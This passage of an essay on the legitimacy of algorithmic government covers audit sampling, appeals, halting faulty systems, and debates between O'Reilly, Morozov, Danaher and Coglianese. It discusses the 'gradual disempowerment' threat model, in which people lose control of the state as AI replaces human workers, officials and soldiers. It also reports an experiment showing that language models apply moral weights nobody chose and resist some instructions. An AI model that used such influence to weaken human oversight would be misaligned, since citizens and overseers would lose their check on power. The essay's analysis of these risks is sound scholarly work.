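Checking a random sample of automated decisions takes the least staff time. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases a week, and a careful check takes 24 minutes. Checking them all would take 4,000 hours, or 100 full-time staff. Checking a random 200 would take 80 hours, or two people. If 2 percent of the decisions are wrong, those two have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 18 percent. Sampling would have exposed a common fault like Robodebt's averaging, but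 it is a weak defence against rare but serious errors.

An agency can also send reviewers the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm, as the workshop participants proposed. It shouldn't let the software alone decide which cases need a human, since mistakes that the software makes confidently would never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

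**Limits on what may change** work well for numbers, as the minimum and maximum tolls on Interstate 405 show. For legal text, an agency could let software correct cross-references and adjust fees for inflation, but not change penalties or the rules on who qualifies for a benefit. The limits have to cover the total change as well as each step. A fee that may rise by 3 percent a month can rise by 43 percent in a year without breaking the monthly limit.

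An expiry date makes a machine-drafted amendment lapse, rather than stay in force, if nobody reviews it. If amendments lapse after two years unless an official renews them, a forgotten mistake eventually disappears. A forgotten protection would disappear too, so expiry dates are a bad fit for safety rules that workers rely on. Renewal also takes time. At 24 drafts a day and 250 working days a year, an agency would soon face 6,000 renewals annually, and officials would be strongly tempted to have a model write the case for each one.

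**Appeal** uses information that the agency lacks, because the person affected usually knows their own circumstances best. In Colorado, claimants and employers can appeal an unemployment decision to an administrative law judge, and quality teams separately audit a random selection of decisions each quarter. Using both is sensible because appeals reveal only the mistakes that affect people who understood the decision letter and had the energy to challenge it. If an agency receives few appeals, its decisions may be good or its letters may be too hard to understand. Pausing a sanction until someone has heard the appeal would protect people better, but it would also give those who are in the wrong a reason to appeal.

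**The power to halt** a system matters most when a fault affects many people at once. National Highways prevented new wrongful cases by cutting off the data from its faulty cameras while engineers looked for a remedy. This power works best when the agency decides beforehand who can use it and when. For example, a rule could stop debt notices whenever more than 3 percent of the weekly sample is wrong. Otherwise the decision falls to a manager who has promised savings and so has a reason to delay. The agency also needs enough trained staff to do the work by hand while the software is off, and they will be hard to find if it has spent years replacing them with software.

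## Whether government of this kind can be legitimate

A government is legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that people must obey. Good results alone don't give it that right. A gang that extorted money from a town and spent it on excellent roads would still have no claim to the money. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes two sources of legitimacy that political scientists recognise. Input legitimacy comes from how decision-makers get their power, for example by winning an election, and output legitimacy comes from solving people's problems. Algorithmic regulation mainly promises output legitimacy.

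Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on what political philosophers have written about legitimacy, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues. Writing out the premises of each main argument makes it easier to see where the argument might fail.

### Who chooses the target

O'Reilly's loop starts from a clearly understood outcome. Evgeny Morozov replied, in MIT Technology Review's *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), that much of politics consists of working out which outcome to seek and how. He feared that government by data would replace "coalition-building, bargaining, and deliberation" with efficient administration, and that officials would no longer have to justify themselves to citizens. His objection can be set out like this:

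1. A feedback loop needs a measurable target, and if the target combines several aims, someone has to decide how much each aim counts.
2. People disagree about how much each aim should count, and data on results can't settle the disagreement.
3. A legitimate government settles such disagreements through politics, where people can argue, bargain, vote, and try again if they lose.
4. Algorithmic regulation therefore lacks legitimacy wherever the people who build the loop settle them instead.

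In an invented example, drivers cover 42 million miles a year on one road. Software counts each death as a set number of hours, adds the hours spent driving, and picks the speed limit with the lowest total. The last three columns show the totals for three different numbers of hours per death, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Limit (mph) | Hours of driving | Deaths | Death = 20,000 hours | Death = 100,000 hours | Death = 200,000 hours |
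|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 840,000 | 2 | 880,000 | 1,040,000 | **1,240,000** |
| 60 | 700,000 | 3 | 760,000 | **1,000,000** | 1,300,000 |
| 70 | 600,000 | 5 | **700,000** | 1,100,000 | 1,600,000 |

The best limit is 70, 60 or 50 miles per hour, depending on the weight given to a death. Raising the limit from 60 to 70 saves 100,000 hours of travel and causes two more deaths, so it is worthwhile only to someone who counts a death as less than 50,000 hours. Two people could agree on every figure for hours and deaths and still want different limits. Better sensors would make those figures more accurate, but they can't measure the weight. Leaving deaths out of the formula is also a choice, because it sets the weight at zero.

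#### Could the loop find its own target?

A loop might not need a settled target, since a government could begin with a rough aim and refine it. In Beyond Transparency, O'Reilly admires startups that work this way, treating themselves as "a machine for learning" and changing course when customers don't come. But a startup can tell it is failing when customers leave, whereas drivers can't switch to another road network. If deaths rise and journeys get shorter, somebody still has to judge whether the road is now better or worse.

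Economists raise a more serious objection, that the weight can be estimated from data. They look at how much extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs and infer what people will give up to avoid a small risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used such research to value a prevented death at $13.2 million for 2023. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, a death counts as much as 660,000 hours, and the limit should be 50.

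A government that ignored this research would probably choose a worse number. But the research measures the risks that people accept for themselves in return for money. On the road, drivers save time, while some of the people killed are cyclists and pedestrians, who save none. Poorer workers also tend to accept danger for less pay, so a government has to decide whether their deaths should count for less. Most governments use a single figure for everyone, which is a political choice and doesn't follow from the wage data.

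O'Reilly has also questioned how often people disagree about goals. In a 2014 Twitter exchange that Tim McCormick published, McCormick asked him about "wicked problems", a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for problems on which people can't agree what a solution would be. O'Reilly answered that being unable to solve every problem was no reason to ignore techniques that work on others. That is fair, and it limits the argument to contested problems, which don't include spam, since hardly anyone wants more of it. But when McCormick asked what the goal would be for San Francisco's housing policy, O'Reilly gave no answer in the exchange.

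One of O'Reilly's early examples is also contested. In the 2011 post where he apparently coined "algorithmic regulation", he discussed a $7.6 billion American programme to prevent foreclosures. After 18 months it had helped about 7,500 homeowners, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly wanted the government to set a goal for the number of mortgages relieved and let the banks work out how to reach it. His plan might well have helped more people, but a bank could reach such a goal by helping the owners whose loans were easiest to fix and leaving out those closest to losing their homes. O'Reilly partly saw this, since he thought it would be even better to specify the conditions that justify changing a loan, but people would argue about those conditions.

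#### Can the legislature settle it?

O'Reilly's main reply is that legislatures would set the goals, agencies would adjust the means and someone would review the algorithms. On this view, the feedback loop is no less legitimate than an agency acting under a statute.

The reply succeeds if the legislature actually chooses the weights. Washington State's legislature came close when it wrote the target speed for express lanes into a statute. Most statutes use vaguer terms, such as "safe" roads, and legislators often have reasons to prefer them. A member who votes for safety avoids having to defend counting a death as 100,000 hours to bereaved families. Vague wording can also allow a bargain between people who would never have agreed on a number. If software then needs a number, an engineer may provide it.

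Periodic review doesn't solve this. Reviewers could find that the software had miscounted deaths, but if the law never set a weight, they would have nothing to compare 20,000 hours with. His reply also assumes an elected legislature. In the United Arab Emirates, the executive makes law by decree, and the Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, is mainly advisory.

When a language model drafts a rule, it can weigh competing values in a way that nobody chose. Engel describes an experiment that tested four models on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. All four models were more willing than human participants to do this by pulling a lever. Claude was very reluctant to push a person off a bridge or let one patient die to save five others, but the other three models were not. The researchers also instructed the models to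 reason from duties or from consequences. Gemini adapted readily, Llama hardly changed, and Claude was hard to persuade that consequences should decide.

Those models are no longer current, and trolley problems are very different from traffic regulations. Still, an agency that switched model suppliers could get a different draft speed limit even though no official had changed their mind. It could prevent this by writing down the weight and instructing the model to use it, though the experiment suggests that it should also check whether the model followed the instruction.

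Morozov would not be satisfied even if an elected legislature set every weight. The software on the invented road can only choose a speed, but people who live beside the road might want a footbridge, a bus service or a ban on lorries, none of which appears in the table. Morozov takes the point further in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, where he disputes the economist Aaron Benanav's proposal for public boards that would weigh efficiency against care, ecology and free time when deciding on investments. Morozov objects that values lose something when they "arrive prepackaged from distant committees", even democratic ones.

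The footbridge example raises a good objection, but an agency can meet it by asking residents what they want before deciding what the software may adjust. The complaint about committees is too broad, because nearly every law comes from a committee that is distant from nearly everyone the law affects. If that distance made a law illegitimate, large countries would have almost no legitimate laws.

Morozov's argument is strongest as a condition that algorithmic regulation must meet. A feedback loop can be legitimate if people with the authority to set its target and weights have done so openly and can change them later.

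### Whether people can follow the procedure

Even if a legislature has set the weight, people may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions, or to influence them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government organised around algorithms, which structure and limit what the people in it can do. He doesn't mean that computers seize power. He thinks algocracies can have real advantages, but he worries that people may be unable to understand the reasoning behind decisions even when nobody is hiding anything. He sets aside the worry that governments collect data secretly.

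He builds on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If public decisions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, then anyone who cares only about results should give those people power. Estlund resists this conclusion because a government has to justify its procedures with reasons that the people living under them can understand and accept. Danaher thinks the same temptation arises with software that gets better results than officials do:

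1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for either.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People used to store similar goods together, so a worker could guess where to find a book. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room, but workers can't find anything without a route from the software. They know why the system exists and can see that it works, but they can't follow it and would struggle to suggest an improvement. Danaher expects public decisions to become just as hard to follow and improve, through a series of steps that are each sensible.

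#### Do people need to understand?

A person who cares only about results will reject the first premise. A laboratory experiment by Engel and his co-authors gives this view some support. Participants earned money from a tedious task and paid a 30 percent tax, which went to an organisation drawn at random from a list of ten. They could pay to switch to a system in which their votes affected the choice. The more influence a system offered, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most participants also believed, correctly, that other people's votes would go to organisations they found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a say largely to influence where the money went.

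This is one experiment, mostly with students, and it concerns what people want rather than what a government owes them. Danaher argues that results can't be all that matters, because a court could then justify cruelty to witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts. He doesn't think procedure is everything either, since a respectful procedure can produce terrible decisions. He weighs both, so a large enough gain in accuracy or fairness could make up for some loss of understanding. He takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that software might treat minorities better than officials with unconscious biases, though he notes that software can copy those biases.

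Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that an opaque government is illegitimate because it goes on to violate duties it has to the public, not because opacity is wrong in itself. He adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so critics who want to show that rule by algorithm is illegitimate would need another argument.

In every system that governments now use, some official or agency chose the software, acts on its results and owes people an explanation. A federal judge took this view of the cancelled humanities grants when she refused to distinguish between the government and ChatGPT. Volkov is probably right that software itself owes nobody an explanation, but that would matter more if no official were behind the decision any longer.

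#### Are algorithms harder to follow than officials?

Lawyers dispute the second premise. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) tested machine learning against the main doctrines of American administrative and constitutional law, including the limits on delegating power, due process, equal protection and the duty to give reasons. They concluded that agencies could satisfy all of them by using it responsibly. In their essay *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), they write that government uses of AI "fit well within existing legal frameworks".

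Part of the case for legitimacy is that a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical objective, which a person has to write. An agency that must state what it is maximising may be easier to hold to account than one that says it balances many factors. Coglianese (2021) goes further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggesting that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system does.

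Government by human officials sets a low standard in some respects. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point to well-documented errors and biases in how officials think, alone and in groups, some of which have led to tragedies. Officials can also be hard to understand. A driver in Singapore couldn't have worked out when officials would bring back the Orchard charge, whereas any driver can check San Francisco's rule for changing parking prices. Engel observes that the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, though he adds that people have thousands of years of practice dealing with one another and hardly any with language models.

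Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts to make and explain many decisions. He regards this as a compromise that a better system would overcome, and he expects software to make the dependence worse, because the organisations that hold large datasets will understand far more than the people whose data they hold. Officials can be opaque too, but a claimant can ask an official for reasons, appeal, and have a lawyer question the official under oath. If the official only passes on a score, the questioning may reveal only that the score was high.

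In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can largely meet demands for openness by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Danaher says that if software picks the people most likely to evade tax, taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just be told that it does this. They don't need every detail, however. An agency might satisfy both positions by publishing the factors, what it told the software to maximise and how often the software was wrong.

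Danaher doubts that agencies will get that far. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and governments keep theirs secret to stop people gaming them. Programmers often can't say why a trained model gave a particular answer. A new program also usually runs on top of several others, so explaining one may not explain the result. These obstacles vary between systems. An agency could still publish a toll formula, but all of them apply to a model that searches thousands of variables for benefit fraud.

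Danaher doubts that citizens could use their own AI assistants to understand the government's systems, because other people would build the assistants and the government would still have better data. He also notes that in the human-computer chess teams of the time, the people who did best were often those who deferred to the computer. Such assistants were mostly hypothetical when he wrote, but today anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a regulation. This helps a great deal with rules that an agency has published, though a chatbot can't explain a formula that the agency withholds.

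Coglianese and Lehr's defence is also about whether automation is lawful, which is a slightly different question from Danaher's. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats legality as necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. This seems right, since a legislature could lawfully authorise a system that nobody understands. Existing law was enough to end Robodebt's averaging of income, but only after four years.

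Coglianese and Lehr defend automated government, but in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs they advise agencies to maintain ways for officials to engage with the public empathically, which software may not do. A person who has lost a benefit may want to tell somebody what happened, whether or not it changes the result.

### Whether the state would still need its citizens

Both arguments so far ask whether a system is legitimate when a government introduces it. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), ask what would keep it that way. They argue that people could lose control of their economy, culture and government through many small decisions to replace human work with AI, without any AI system rebelling and without anyone planning it. The part about government runs roughly as follows:

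1. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and fight.
2. AI could do much of what states need citizens for.
3. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to answer to them.
4. As AI takes over this work, citizens are therefore likely to lose influence, even if elections continue.

Taxes are the simplest example of how a government depends on its people. If most of a country's income comes from wages, a government that impoverishes its workers also ruins its own budget. If most of it comes from companies that run on AI, the government can neglect workers without losing much revenue, and has more reason to listen to the companies. Governments also depend on their staff. An official can refuse an unlawful order, leak it or carry it out slowly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing these people with software would remove a check that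 no constitution spells out. Laws that AI systems write and apply could also become too complicated for people to use without AI.

The argument applies even when an elected legislature sets the loop's target and the formula is published. The choice of target was left to the legislature because voters could punish it for choosing badly, and Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that this power would survive on its own.

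#### How well the premises hold up

Oil states are the nearest historical comparison for the first premise, because they can fund themselves from something other than their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but researchers disagree about whether oil is the cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found that rising resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still among the most democratic countries in the world.

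Norway was already an established democracy, though, and its government has continued to need Norwegians as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. No state has yet been able to dispense with nearly all of its citizens' labour, so there is no precedent for how such a state would act. Retired people also complicate the argument, since they do little paid work but governments still court them. However, they vote, and everyone else hopes to retire one day. It is harder to say whether votes would protect a whole population that had stopped working.

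The second premise is a forecast. Agencies still need many people, including experts to check what the software produces. This is a better reason to doubt claims about timing than to dismiss the argument, which concerns what happens as AI improves. Governments can also choose to keep people in particular jobs, such as judge or police officer, after software could do the work, but they would have to keep paying for this while rival states did not.

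Some AI safety researchers object mainly to the third premise. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, citizens who lose their bargaining power as workers could still use AI to follow what the government is doing, organise and vote for people who would protect their interests. They could also own shares in the companies that replaced them.

Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that votes and property depend on institutions that enforce them. A well-advised citizen who knows exactly what is going wrong still can't do much about it if the government can ignore a strike and the courts no longer restrain it. This seems persuasive about a state that no longer depends on its people, but less so about the years before that, when voters would still have power and better advice than ever. The argument therefore depends on whether people would notice the change in time, which is hard when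 each step is small and reasonable on its own.

Engin and colleagues propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable the software becomes. They base it on accountability, not on any claim that people decide better. It would partly address what Kulveit and his co-authors fear by keeping a person whom the public could blame or remove, but it wouldn't restore the state's need for tax revenue from wages.

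### Why public acceptance is not enough

A simpler test of legitimacy would be to ask people whether they accept automated decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports two surveys in Switzerland, each of about 1,500 people, one before the launch of ChatGPT and one after. The questions covered seven decisions, some public, such as whether to release a prisoner, and some private, such as whether to grant a loan. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions to people alone rose from 18 to 26 percent.

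The two surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and the averages mix public decisions with private ones. Still, the surveys suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't automatically make people comfortable with it. Keeping a person involved seems to make its use more acceptable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported a human decision-maker.

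Engel distinguishes legitimacy as a belief people hold from legitimacy as a justification a government actually has. Surveys measure the belief. On the invented road, 90 percent of drivers might accept the software's speed limit because they assume it counts a death as 200,000 hours. If it counts a death as 20,000 hours, they have accepted a rule the software doesn't use.

Governments can also raise acceptance without changing a decision. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) had an AI interviewer ask people about their experiences with policy issues, then built an interactive display that showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people all saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted them more and understood other people's views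 better.

People who lose a vote have a better reason to accept the result if they have heard why others wanted it, and democracies depend on losers accepting results. Showing people those reasons could therefore be a real improvement. But it could also make a badly made decision look better, and Engel expects governments to use AI to personalise their persuasion. Greater acceptance is good evidence of legitimacy only if people have learned something true and relevant about how the government decided.

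Surveys of the general public can also miss the people a system harms. Robodebt's unlawful claims reached fewer than 2 percent of Australians. Even if nearly everyone else had approved of recovering welfare overpayments, the debts would still have been false. An unpopular system can still be legitimate. Drivers near Seattle may resent the $15 maximum toll, but a public board voted on it openly.
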